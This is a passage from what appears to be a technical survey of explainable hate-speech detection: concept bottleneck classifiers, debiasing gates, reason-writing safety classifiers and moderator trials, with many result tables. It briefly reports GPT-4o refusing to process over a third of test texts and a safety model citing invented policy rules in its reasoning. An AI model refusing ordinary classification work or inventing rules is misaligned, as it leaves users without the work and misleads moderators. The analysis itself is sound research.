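None of the three concepts names a group, so the word "gay" can raise the probability of hate speech only by raising a concept score. Suppose the classifier gives "I am a gay person, ask me anything" scores of 0.5 for insult, 0.1 for threat and 0.4 for dehumanisation, which produce a probability of 0.41. If replacing "gay" with "straight" lowers all three scores to 0.05, the probability falls to 0.07. A bottleneck makes this identity-term bias easier to locate, because anyone can see that the insult and dehumanisation scores are wrong, but it doesn't remove the bias by itself.

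The three concepts also can't separate hate speech from a personal insult. "You are vermin", said to a neighbour, could get the same scores as the same insult aimed at a group. Adding the concept "mentions a group" would not solve this, because in a weighted sum each concept contributes the same amount whatever the other scores are. A positive weight would also raise the score of every harmless post about a group. "Attacks a group" would work better, but that concept is nearly the same as the hate-speech label.

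### A bottleneck made of adjectives

In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck for hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate). Its concepts are about 240 adjectives, including "insulting", "threatening", "dehumanizing", "polite" and "fact-based". They took a first set from published descriptions of hate and counter speech, then extended it with the help of social scientists.

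No annotator scores the posts. The classifier works in four steps:

1. It asks a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whether one adjective describes the post, and repeats this for every adjective.
2. It adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that would start the answer with "yes". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.55 and "yes" has 0.10, the adjective scores 0.65.
3. It multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1, called a relevance gate, which depends on all the scores.
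4. A small neural network turns the results into a label.

With the adjective scores in a vector *v*, the third step is

$z = \text{sigmoid}(Wv) \odot v$

where *W* is a table of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The language model stays unchanged, and training adjusts only the gate and the small network. Using probabilities instead of the model's written answers gives graded scores that don't vary from one run to the next.

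Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues describe the classifier as lightweight because it has 76,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 560 million for XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT. But the method also requires running Llama on about 240 questions for every post. The researchers reduce this computation by storing the calculations for the part of the prompt that never changes.

The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs. The last two columns are label-only classifiers.

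| Dataset | Task | Adjective bottleneck | Logistic regression on the same adjectives | XLM-RoBERTa-large | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval | Offensive or other, in German | 0.781 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.676 |
| HS-CS | Hate, counter speech or neutral | 0.581 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.545 |
| ELF22 | Overt or covert trolling | 0.693 | 0.671 | 0.680 | 0.683 |
| TSNH | Counter speech or not | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.781 | 0.773 |
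| CONAN | Seven types of reply to hate speech | 0.630 | 0.602 | 0.746 | 0.744 |

Over all five datasets, the bottleneck averages 0.685 and XLM-RoBERTa-large 0.713. The bottleneck scores best on HS-CS and ELF22, but its leads over the better label-only model, 0.009 and 0.010, are about as large as the standard deviations across runs, so these are closer to ties than wins. Its loss on CONAN, 0.116, is far too large to be chance. Only GermEval and HS-CS test whether a classifier can find offensive or hateful posts, and on those the bottleneck does about as well as the best label-only model.

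Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also show that the bottleneck beats the best published result on four of the five datasets. But their own XLM-RoBERTa-large beats the published results on the same four, so concepts can't be the reason.

### How readable is the decision?

The three-concept example is easy to follow because each concept adds a visible amount to the total. The adjective bottleneck is harder to read. The gate for "threatening" depends on the scores of all the other adjectives, and the small network then mixes them again. The bottleneck's explanations list the adjectives with the largest scores after the gate but don't show which label each one supports. "Exclusionary" is among the top ten adjectives in the paper's sample explanations for hate speech, counter speech and neutral speech.

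The logistic regression in the table avoids this problem because it is a weighted sum, as in the example. Its macro F1 is only 0.004 lower on both GermEval and HS-CS. It looks like the better choice for finding offensive or hateful posts when the purpose of the bottleneck is to make the decision readable.

Many of the adjectives, including "offensive", "toxic" and "hateful", are also close in meaning to the labels, so part of the bottleneck is just Llama's own verdict. In one version, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues penalised adjectives that scored highly in more than one class. The adjective with the highest average score for hate speech was then "hateful", and a moderator would learn little from that explanation.

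Fifteen of the researchers' colleagues rated the top five adjectives for a set of replies from CONAN. They judged 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. The relevant share was 62% for replies that state facts and 25% for replies that ask a question. These ratings measure plausibility and cover only counter speech.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues don't report any bias scores. These might be useful because the adjectives include "Islamophobic", "anti-Semitic", "homophobic" and "transphobic". Llama may be more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether "My Muslim neighbour baked us a cake" is Islamophobic than when asked about the same sentence without "Muslim". Mentioning a group could then affect the label by itself. Swapping the group names in harmless sentences and comparing the adjective scores would show whether this happens, without any new training.

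### Learning concepts first and naming them later

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, and a list drawn up in advance may leave out something important. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, therefore let training find the concepts and named them afterwards. They attached a small module to every layer of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. Each module converts a token's vector into 40 concept scores, uses gates to turn some of them down, and combines the scores of all the tokens. ModernBERT has 22 layers, which makes 880 concepts. The raw score for a label such as "toxic" is

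$o = b + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} a_{\ell}\, c_{\ell j}\, w_{j}$

where $c_{\ell j}$ is the score of concept *j* at layer *ℓ*, $a_\ell$ is the weight on that layer, $w_j$ is the weight on the concept and *b* is a constant. Each product $a_\ell c_{\ell j} w_j$ is the concept's support for the label. Extra terms in the loss encourage the model to use few concepts at once and to avoid duplicates.

Ranjbar and colleagues trained it on 1.44 million comments from Civil Comments and compared it with an ordinary ModernBERT:

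| Measure | ModernBERT, labels only | ModernBERT with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for toxicity | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| AUC for toxicity | 0.973 | 0.971 |
| Macro F1 over six labels | 0.594 | 0.579 |

The concepts lower F1 on toxicity by 0.008. The drop is small but probably real, because the standard deviations over five runs are 0.001 and 0.004.

Researchers tested whether the classifier uses its concepts by switching off those that most supported the toxic label in comments it had correctly called toxic. The predicted probability of toxicity fell by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 when they switched off the same number of random concepts. They don't state how many concepts they switched off for toxicity, but in a parallel experiment on emotions they removed the top ten for each label.

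The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because most concepts removed at random were already inactive. Ten concepts account for about 96% of all concept activity in the toxicity model, while ten picked at random from 880 would account for about 1%. A harder control would remove active concepts that don't support the toxic label.

The test also does not show that the concepts are meaningful. In the emotion experiment, a version without the extra loss terms had more overlapping concepts but a larger difference between targeted and random removal (0.368, against 0.282 with them). Ranjbar and colleagues also note that removal shows that the classifier relies on a concept, not that the concept corresponds to a human idea.

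### Turning concepts down to reduce bias

Ranjbar and colleagues don't claim that a bottleneck is automatically less biased. After training, they froze the whole classifier and fitted one more set of gates, with a multiplier for each concept and label and a small correction to the constant. Rather than choose by hand which concepts to turn down, they fitted the gates to keep predictions close to the original ones while reducing both false alarms on posts that mention a group and score changes when one identity term replaces another.

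These are the full results for toxicity, averaged over five runs:

| Measure | Better if | Before the gate | After the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Higher | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| BPSN AUC | Higher | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| BNSP AUC | Higher | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Worst accuracy gap between groups | Lower | 0.183 | 0.160 |
| Mean score shift under swapped terms | Lower | 0.448 | 0.236 |
| Score shift at the 90th percentile | Lower | 1.096 | 0.587 |
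| Consistency under swapped terms | Higher | 0.929 | 0.960 |
| F1 | Higher | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| AUC | Higher | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| AUPRC | Higher | 0.798 | 0.784 |
| Calibration error | Lower | 0.279 | 0.315 |
| Brier score (squared error of the probabilities) | Lower | 0.152 | 0.150 |

BPSN AUC, the score that best captures false alarms on harmless posts about a group, rose by 0.030, which means about 31% fewer pairs in which a harmless post about a group scores above a toxic post about something else. But BNSP AUC fell. Pairs in which a toxic post about a group scores below a harmless post about something else became about 60% more common, from a lower starting point. Both changes are several times larger than the standard deviations.

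Subgroup AUC hardly moved, so the classifier did not get better at telling toxic from harmless posts about the same group. The pattern is consistent with gates that lower the scores of posts about groups regardless of what the posts say. The gates may be unable to do much else, because they are fixed after training. If a concept adds 0.8 to the raw score whenever a post mentions Muslims, a gate of 0.5 reduces this to 0.4 whether the post is friendly or hateful. The result is fewer wrongly flagged posts but more missed abuse, a trade that a site might reasonably want but should make knowingly.

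The score shifts under swapped terms are in raw scores, not probabilities. A shift of 0.448 would move a post's probability from 0.50 to 0.61, and a shift of 0.236 would move it from 0.50 to 0.56. Some of the improvement could come from the gates shrinking all scores, since halving every raw score also halves every shift. At least part of the improvement must be real, though, because a penalty keeps the gates close to 1, and shrinking all scores equally can't raise BPSN AUC, which depends only on ranking.

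Ranjbar and colleagues give bias scores for the concept model before and after the gate, but not for ordinary ModernBERT trained only on labels, which is the most important comparison. The concept model's initial BPSN AUC of 0.905 could be better or worse than that of the label-only classifier. Their results show that adjusting concepts can reduce bias, but not that deciding through concepts makes a classifier fairer.

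The concepts may also have been unnecessary. The same kind of gate could multiply the numbers in ordinary ModernBERT's final vector, with the same training goals. If that worked equally well, the training goals would explain the result, not the concepts. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on identity terms reduces false alarms without any concepts.

### Can a concept score carry hidden information?

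A score labelled "insult" may also carry other information, such as whether the post names a group. Suppose the first part of a classifier gives 0.7 to most insulting posts and 0.9 to insulting posts that name a group. Both scores count as correct if anything above 0.5 means "insult". But the second part, which makes the final decision from the concept scores, can use the difference to detect group names, and someone reading the list of concepts would not know.

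How easily this can happen depends on the training. Koh and colleagues compared three methods. Independent training teaches *f* with the annotators' concept labels. Sequential training teaches *g* first and then fits *f* to its predicted scores. Joint training adjusts both at once, so errors in the final label can reshape the concept scores:

$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$

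With a small λ, accurate concepts matter less than an accurate label. For the birds, where λ was 0.01, the error rates were:

| Training | Error on species | Error on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concepts | 17.5% | – |

Joint training gave an error rate 4.4 percentage points lower than sequential training on species, although it predicted the concepts only slightly more accurately. Koh and colleagues point out that joint training can modify the concepts to improve the final prediction, so the extra accuracy may come from information that the concepts' names don't describe. This problem doesn't arise everywhere, since joint and sequential training gave the same error on the x-rays.

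In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) use post-hoc explanations to argue that the learned concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The equivalent for hate speech would be a "threat" score that depends on the name of a group and not on the threatening words. Post-hoc methods have faults too, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to test what each score depends on.

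One answer is to train the parts independently and round each concept score to 0 or 1 before computing the label. Rounding removes small differences, such as 0.7 versus 0.9. The classifier loses some accuracy, and it has to count a mildly insulting post as either insulting or not.

In Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues' classifier, the labels can't reshape Llama's adjective scores, because training never changes Llama. But the scores may still share general information about how unpleasant a post is. When GPT-4o wrote a new list of 321 adjectives, only 23.8% of the experts' adjectives had a match in it, even counting synonyms. With the new list, macro F1 was still 0.778 on GermEval and 0.720 on TSNH, compared with 0.781 and 0.739 with the experts' list. Performance on unseen posts also levelled off at about 100 randomly chosen adjectives.

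Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the names matter less than they seem to. Adding irrelevant adjectives, such as "wooden" and "seasonal", would help show which explanation is right. If the scores for these adjectives also predicted the labels, the scores would have to contain information that the adjectives don't name.

Overlapping adjectives also make corrections less useful. Shuffling one adjective's scores among all the test posts lowered macro F1 by less than 0.004 on average and by at most 0.037, for "insulting" on GermEval. In the three-concept example, correcting one score reversed the decision, but a moderator correcting one adjective out of 240 would probably change the label much less often. Some newer bottlenecks model how concepts depend on each other. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025)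 describes one that represents the correlations with a multivariate normal distribution, so correcting "threatening" could also adjust "intimidating".

### When training uses the answer to correct the concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, put label information into the concepts deliberately. They asked ChatGPT for a list of concepts for each class, then scored every text by how similar its vector was to each concept's vector. Before training the bottleneck, they "corrected" these scores:

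$S'_i = S_i \ \text{ if } S_i > 0 \text{ and concept } i \text{ belongs to the correct class}, \qquad S'_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$

In a hate-speech classifier, this correction would set the insult score to zero for every post labelled harmless, including replies that quote an insult to condemn it and friendly remarks between people who swear at each other. The bottleneck would then learn to predict insults only in posts that annotators called hateful, rather than insults in general. If annotators had wrongly labelled some harmless posts about gay people as hateful, the correction would pass that mistake on to the concepts.

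The correction does improve accuracy, by 1 to 5 percentage points on four datasets, which is enough for the bottleneck to match an ordinary RoBERTa. Sun and colleagues present it as a way to remove errors that the similarity scores introduce. That defence is reasonable when a class and its concepts nearly coincide, as with sports news and "mentions a team", but it is weaker for hate speech, where the same words appear in both hateful and non-hateful text.

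Their results provide little evidence about toxicity classification, because the four datasets contain film reviews, business reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries. They also built a chatbot with a concept bottleneck that detects toxic queries and lets the user steer its replies. But its ability to detect toxic queries doesn't show whether harmless queries get a higher toxicity score when they mention a group.

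### Missing and misleading concepts

A bottleneck can't use information that its concepts don't capture. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also trained a version that receives both the adjective scores and the vector from a smaller XLM-RoBERTa, which provides a rough test of how much their adjectives miss.

| Dataset | Adjectives only | Text only | Adjectives and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.768 |
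| HS-CS | 0.581 | 0.524 | 0.551 |
| CONAN | 0.630 | 0.729 | 0.714 |

Adding the text helped a great deal on CONAN, so the adjectives must leave out something that distinguishes types of counter speech. On GermEval and HS-CS, adding the text lowered the score. The list therefore seems complete enough for finding offensive and hateful posts, or at least as useful as what this smaller model can extract from the text. The combined version is not a true bottleneck because the text also affects the label directly, so correcting the adjectives no longer controls the decision.

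Language models can also score a concept wrongly. In one example from HS-CS, the comment to classify was an insult using a slur for disabled people, and the preceding post contained a sexual remark about women. The bottleneck's top adjectives for the comment included "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which describe the earlier post. The classification was right, but a moderator who copied the explanation would have recorded the wrong reason. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses such errors by measuring the uncertainty of each machine-made concept label and using it in training. This should reduce the influence of doubtful labels, but it can't add concepts missing from the list.

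Learning the concepts from data, as Ranjbar and colleagues do, avoids the need for a complete list but makes the names less reliable. They collected the phrases that activated each concept most strongly, had two language models suggest names, and had a third choose between them. In a check of 100 toxicity concepts, 62% of the names met the strict standard for matching the evidence. However, language models also did the checking, and its three rounds agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47). Only about 22 of the 880 concepts were clearly active, so the result may not apply to the ones that decide most labels.

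Wrong names could mislead anyone who relies on them to adjust the classifier. One concept's name included "Anti-Muslim sentiment", but most of the phrases behind it were crude sexual language. Someone who switched it off to make the classifier react less to posts about Muslims would mainly weaken its ability to detect obscenity. Ranjbar and colleagues treat the names as summaries for inspection, and their debiasing gate doesn't use them. Anyone who adjusts a concept by hand should first read the phrases that activate it, then switch it off on a set of test posts and see which predictions change.

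## What changes when a language model writes the reasons?

A concept bottleneck can only give reasons from its list of concepts. A language model can write something like "the writer repeats an insult in order to condemn it", which highlighted words can't express and few such lists would include. But a language model's explanation reads well whether or not the reason it gives affected the label.

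### Learning to write a reason and a label

Training requires thousands of texts with explanations. People wrote the explanations in Social Bias Frames, but developers now often have a larger model write them. HateCOT, one large collection, has more than 52,000 samples of abuse, each with a label and a free-text explanation. Training on it helps models recognise unfamiliar kinds of abuse, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026).

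Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a safety classifier, a program that checks what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each conversation together with its correct label and had it write out the steps leading to that label. This produced 127,544 examples with between three and four steps each. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters to write the steps and the label themselves:

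$L = -\log P(\text{reason}, \text{label} \mid \text{text})$

A language model writes one token at a time, so this loss is a sum over all the tokens in the output. The 8-billion-parameter classifier writes about 260 tokens per text, compared with 17 for a version without reasons. More than 90% of the tokens in the loss therefore come from the reason, so training mostly teaches the classifier to write explanations like GPT-4o's.

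Giving GPT-4o the annotators' label prevents it from explaining a wrong guess, but also leads it to produce justifications for the annotators' mistakes. If they had labelled "I am a gay man" as toxic, GPT-4o would have to make up a reason, and the smaller model would learn it. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA used the same approach in *Safety Through Reasoning*, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. They read 100 of its explanations and found that many were repetitive, were too long or openly referred to the label it had been given. They filtered out such explanations and generated new ones.

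In GuardReasoner's second training stage, the model writes several outputs for each text, and Liu and colleagues keep the texts that received both right and wrong labels. They then train the model to prefer outputs with the right label. OpenAI trained its internal Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Both methods reward a correct label whatever reason comes with it, so a model that misreads a hateful post but still labels it correctly gets the same reward as one that understood it.

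### Reasons before and after the label

GuardReasoner writes its reason first. ThinkGuard, a classifier by Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkGuard*, gives the label first and then an explanation. For a text *x*, a label *y* and a reason *r*, the two orders divide the same probability differently:

$\text{reason first:} \quad P(r, y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$

$\text{label first:} \quad P(r, y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\, P(r \mid x, y)$

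In the second line, the probability of the label doesn't depend on *r*. The model chooses the label before it writes the explanation, so deleting or rewriting the explanation can't change the label. Training on explanations may have improved the model in general, but the explanation a moderator reads did not affect the label.

Suppose a label-first classifier labels the reply "Calling gay people vermin is disgusting" as hateful because of the word "vermin". The explanation then has to fit that label, so the classifier might write that the reply compares gay people to vermin. A reason-first classifier could write that the author objects to the insult, and then use that reason to choose the label.

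Writing the reason before the label makes faithfulness possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the label also depends on the text. The model could react to the word "gay" and write an acceptable reason that leads to the same label. One test would be to replace the reason with one that supports the opposite label. If the label almost never changed, the reasons would have little influence on it.

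Wen and colleagues trained one version of their classifier to give the label before the reason and another to give the reason first. With 15,000 training examples, the label-first version had an accuracy of 81.2% and a macro F1 of 76.4%, compared with 78.1% and 69.3% for the reason-first version. With 9,000 examples, the label-first version was again more accurate, but its ordinary F1 was slightly lower (69.9% against 71.0%). The more accurate version thus gave its label before its explanation, so the explanation couldn't affect the label. The comparison doesn't measure faithfulness, and it covers only one model and one dataset.

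### Do language models choose the same words as people?

Trager and colleagues asked two language models whether each tweet in MFTCXplain was hate speech, which moral categories it expressed and which words justified those categories. The table shows the results for prompts that contained no examples. "Overlap" is again the number of shared words divided by the number of words that either side chose.

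| Language | Llama 3.3 70B, hate F1 | Overlap | GPT-4o mini, hate F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.739 | 0.347 | 0.738 | 0.300 |
| Italian | 0.836 | 0.367 | 0.826 | 0.414 |
| Persian | 0.695 | 0.313 | 0.642 | 0.266 |
| Portuguese | 0.642 | 0.287 | 0.624 | 0.235 |

Portuguese is the only language with a human comparison. Two annotators' rationales overlapped by 0.55 to 0.63, about twice the models' overlap. But the annotators had discussed their disagreements first, and the models tended to choose many more words. If an annotator marks three words and a model chooses those three and six others, the overlap is only 0.33. When Trager and colleagues compared each model's answer with the human rationale it matched best, Llama's overlap in Portuguese rose to 0.557.

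The annotators also marked text to justify a moral category, not the hate label. The models often chose a different category (their F1 on this task was between 0.23 and 0.38) and so were justifying a different judgement. The low overlap between the models' marks and the annotators' is therefore weak evidence that language models misunderstand why a tweet is hateful.

Asking the models to work step by step did not help. Hate F1 and overlap each fell in six of the eight combinations of model and language.

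Rehman and colleagues asked three language models directly for the hateful words in Telugu, Hindi and English posts, without giving them any training examples. Asking directly makes the X-MuTeST results easier to interpret. The last row shows the most accurate classifier trained only on labels for each language. Each of these classifiers is a relative of BERT, and LIME was used to identify the words it relied on.

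| Model | Telugu accuracy | Token F1 | Hindi accuracy | Token F1 | English accuracy | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.648 | 0.389 | 0.546 | 0.394 | 0.780 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.636 | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.426 | 0.756 | 0.400 |
| Mistral (July 2024) | 0.640 | 0.345 | 0.716 | 0.398 | 0.792 | 0.393 |
| Label-only classifier with LIME | 0.860 | 0.552 | 0.854 | 0.307 | 0.831 | 0.391 |

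In Hindi, Llama matched the human marks best but had the lowest accuracy. About 66% of the Hindi tweets are not hateful, so labelling every tweet as non-hateful would have been more accurate than both Llama and GPT-4o. Judging from its accuracy and F1, Llama flagged roughly 70% of the non-hateful tweets. A model that finds offensive words well can evidently still be bad at judging whether a post is hateful.

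The Telugu results may be too low because Rehman and colleagues converted the comments from Latin to Telugu script with a program that made errors. These language models all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Rehman and colleagues give no faithfulness scores for the language models because their prompts didn't return probabilities. They could still have deleted the chosen words and counted how often the label changed. The final explanation in their own method includes words that Llama picked separately, which can't show what the classifier used.

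### Safety classifiers that write reasons

GuardReasoner, ThinkGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard mainly check conversations with chatbots. Hate is one of many kinds of harm they cover, and their developers report no results on HateXplain. The closest tests are ToxicChat, which contains people's messages to a chatbot, and a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. The table gives F1 in percent. Scores are comparable only between rows from the same developer.

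| Developer of | Classifier | Output | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | Label | 53.1 | 79.7 |
| GuardReasoner | WildGuard, 7B | Label | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| GuardReasoner | GuardReasoner, 8B | Reason, then label | 78.8 | 72.0 |
| ThinkGuard | LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | Label | 43.4 | 77.2 |
| ThinkGuard | The same, trained further on labels | Label | 56.0 | 75.6 |
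| ThinkGuard | ThinkGuard, 8B | Label, then reason | 63.5 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss-20b | Reason, then label | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Reason, then label | 79.9 | 82.9 |

LLaMA Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, scores 53.1 on ToxicChat in one paper and 43.4 in the other, so the testing procedure alone can change a score by almost ten points.

GuardReasoner beats both label-only classifiers on ToxicChat, but its training data included other ToxicChat messages. On the OpenAI data it scores almost eight points below LLaMA Guard 3. Liu and colleagues argue that wrong labels in the test data are part of the problem. Three people who could see GuardReasoner's predictions and explanations reviewed its apparent errors, and after their corrections its score on the OpenAI data rose from 72.0 to 83.4. Correcting only the labels that a classifier disagreed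 with almost always raises its score, as in Eilertsen and colleagues' review of HateXplain. LLaMA Guard 3's score fell from 79.7 to 77.7 under the new labels.

ThinkGuard has a better control, because Wen and colleagues trained two versions of LLaMA Guard 3 on the same data, one with labels alone and the other, ThinkGuard, with labels and explanations. On BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the training examples, training on labels alone raised macro F1 by 26 points over the original LLaMA Guard 3, and training with explanations raised it by 27. Explanations helped more on two unfamiliar datasets, adding 7.5 points on ToxicChat and 4.9 on WildGuardMix, but made almost no difference on the OpenAI data.

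gpt-oss-safeguard is built to apply whatever written policy a site supplies along with the text. A site could give it a rule that allows reclaimed slurs and later change the rule without retraining. Traditional classifiers never see the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples. But a classifier doesn't have to write reasons to be flexible in this way, since LLaMA Guard, which outputs only labels, also accepts custom categories of harm. The gpt-oss-safeguard scores come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). They show a gain of about four points over gpt-oss-20b on both datasets, but that model also writes reasons, so the gain comes from the extra training. There is no label-only model of the same size in the comparison.

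OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy. A moderator could therefore see an invented rule cited with confidence.

### Is it the reasons, the size or the extra computation?

A classifier that writes reasons can have at least three advantages over one that outputs only a label. It may be a larger model, it may have learned from the explanations, and it does more computation on each text because every token it writes takes another pass through the network.

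ThinkGuard compares two model versions of the same size, and both choose the label before writing anything else, so neither size nor extra computation can explain its gains on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. The gains must come from training, unless they are chance. Wen and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

Sreedhar and colleagues separated the effects more fully. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dataset in several ways. One version learned from labels for half of the examples and from reasons for the other half, with a marker in the prompt indicating which to produce. Users can therefore switch the reasons on or off without changing the model. The table shows average F1 on ordinary safety tests and on tests with custom policies, which can contradict the rules used in training.

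| Trained on | Writes reasons when used | Safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | No | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasons | Yes | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence reasons | Yes | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Half labels, half reasons | No | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Half labels, half reasons | Yes | 0.846 | 0.868 |

Training partly on reasons raised F1 on the safety tests from 0.832 to 0.847, even when the model wrote no reasons during testing. Having it write them did not change the score. One-sentence reasons worked as well as full explanations, which averaged about 300 tokens. The small improvement therefore seems to come from training. The standard deviations are usually below 0.005, but they only measure variation across repeated outputs from one trained model, so retraining could shift the scores by more.

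If a classifier does equally well without writing its reasons, it doesn't need to write them to reach most of its labels. The reasons may still be faithful, meaning that they accurately describe the decision, but the scores aren't evidence of that.

Writing reasons did help with custom policies, where F1 rose from 0.855 to 0.868. The gain was larger on one of these tests, which includes settings such as games where slurs are acceptable; F1 there rose from 0.832 to 0.865. This may be because a model that has learned one set of rules needs intermediate steps to apply another. Since sites define hate speech differently, the improvement on custom policies could be the best argument for the extra computation.

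GuardReasoner reports a much larger gain from training on reasons, but its baseline looks faulty. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 83.3% F1 over three tasks, compared with 67.5% for a model trained on the same data without reasons. However, a model trained without reasons on just one of the four source datasets averages 78.9%, and the mixed-data baseline gets worse as the model gets larger. If the better of these two label-only models is used for each task, the baseline average rises to 80.6% and the gain falls to about 2.8 points. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, with reasons in both cases, adds 2.3 points.

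Asking prompted models with no special training to reason step by step gives mixed results. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-4o's F1 by 9 points on ToxicChat and 14.5 on the OpenAI data, but changed GPT-4's by less than one point on either. GPT-4o had refused to process more than a third of the texts, and the tests counted each refusal as a label of "harmful", so part of its gain could come from fewer refusals.

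None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of explanations from the effect of learning from a much larger model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and its explanations may pass on knowledge that the labels lack. A fairer control would be to train the small model on the large model's probabilities for each label, without any explanations.

Writing reasons takes extra computation, which becomes substantial on a busy site. GuardReasoner takes 36 milliseconds per text on one high-end processor, compared with 14 for the label-only version. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what its Safety Reasoner reviews, but in some recent launches it still used up to 16% of its total computation on those reviews.

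### Identity terms and written reasons

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) runs a swap test on recent language models, changing only the name of the group in sentences from HateCheck. It uses seven groups. The table shows how often the change reversed the label on hateful sentences.

| Model | Hateful templates with a reversed label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 10.5% | 7.4–13.8% |
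| DeepSeek | 6.2% | 3.7–8.9% |
| GLM | 2.2% | 0.6–3.7% |
| MiniMax | 0.9% | 0.0–2.2% |

All four models have a balanced accuracy of at least 95% on HateCheck, far better than the older BERT classifiers, although this public test may have been in their training data. Some of them still detect the same insult less reliably when it targets certain groups.

These figures don't show whether writing reasons makes the problem better or worse. No published study appears to measure identity-term bias in the same hate-speech classifier with and without written reasons, although one may well exist because the field is growing fast. gpt-oss-safeguard does better than gpt-oss on BBQ, a test of stereotypes in question answering, but both models write reasons and the test doesn't involve moderation.

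Research on other tasks suggests that looking for prejudice in a classifier's written reasons would miss some of its biased decisions. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) examined more than 27,000 pieces of written reasoning from five models in tests of gender bias, and found that openly biased statements were only one of several patterns that accompanied biased answers. Removing the reasoning is also risky. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), switching it off lowered two models' accuracy on bias tests by more than 10 percentage points, even though the reasoning could add to social bias.

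Sreedhar and colleagues' classifier would suit the missing experiment because it can label text with or without writing reasons. Researchers could run it both ways on HateCheck's sentences with the group names swapped, and count the reversed labels. They should include harmless sentences such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", since a classifier that writes reasons might produce a reason to flag them.

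## Do explanations help moderators?

Moderators still make most decisions about hate speech. Human moderators handled 99.75% of the more than 2 million hate-speech posts that X removed, according to a 2024 report from the site cited in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Explanations could help moderators decide faster or more accurately, show them when to trust the classifier, or make the work less distressing.

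Researchers measure speed as the number of seconds a person spends on each post, and accuracy as the share of decisions that match a reference label. That label often comes from crowd workers, so a moderator who disagrees with it may be right. Researchers measure distress by asking people how they feel before and after the task.

Trust is harder to measure because more of it isn't always better. People should accept the classifier's decision when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so researchers have to count the two cases separately. The figures below come from an invented example in which people review flagged posts, a fifth of which are harmless.

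| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags that people accept | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong flags that people accept | 40% | 60% |
| Difference | 50 points | 35 points |
| Correct decisions overall | 84% | 84% |

Explanations can lead people to accept more flags, both correct and wrong. Their overall accuracy can stay the same even though they get worse at telling correct flags from wrong ones. Overall accuracy alone would not reveal this over-reliance in a trial. In exploratory results from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations followed an AI's predictions more often, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy barely changed.

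### A trial with working moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, none of them new to the job. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three conditions:

- The post alone.
- The post with a generic explanation, which was the text of the policy rule that it supposedly broke.
- The post with a structured explanation, which tagged phrases in the post and named their role. In "[group] are parasites", for example, the tags identify "[group]" as the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

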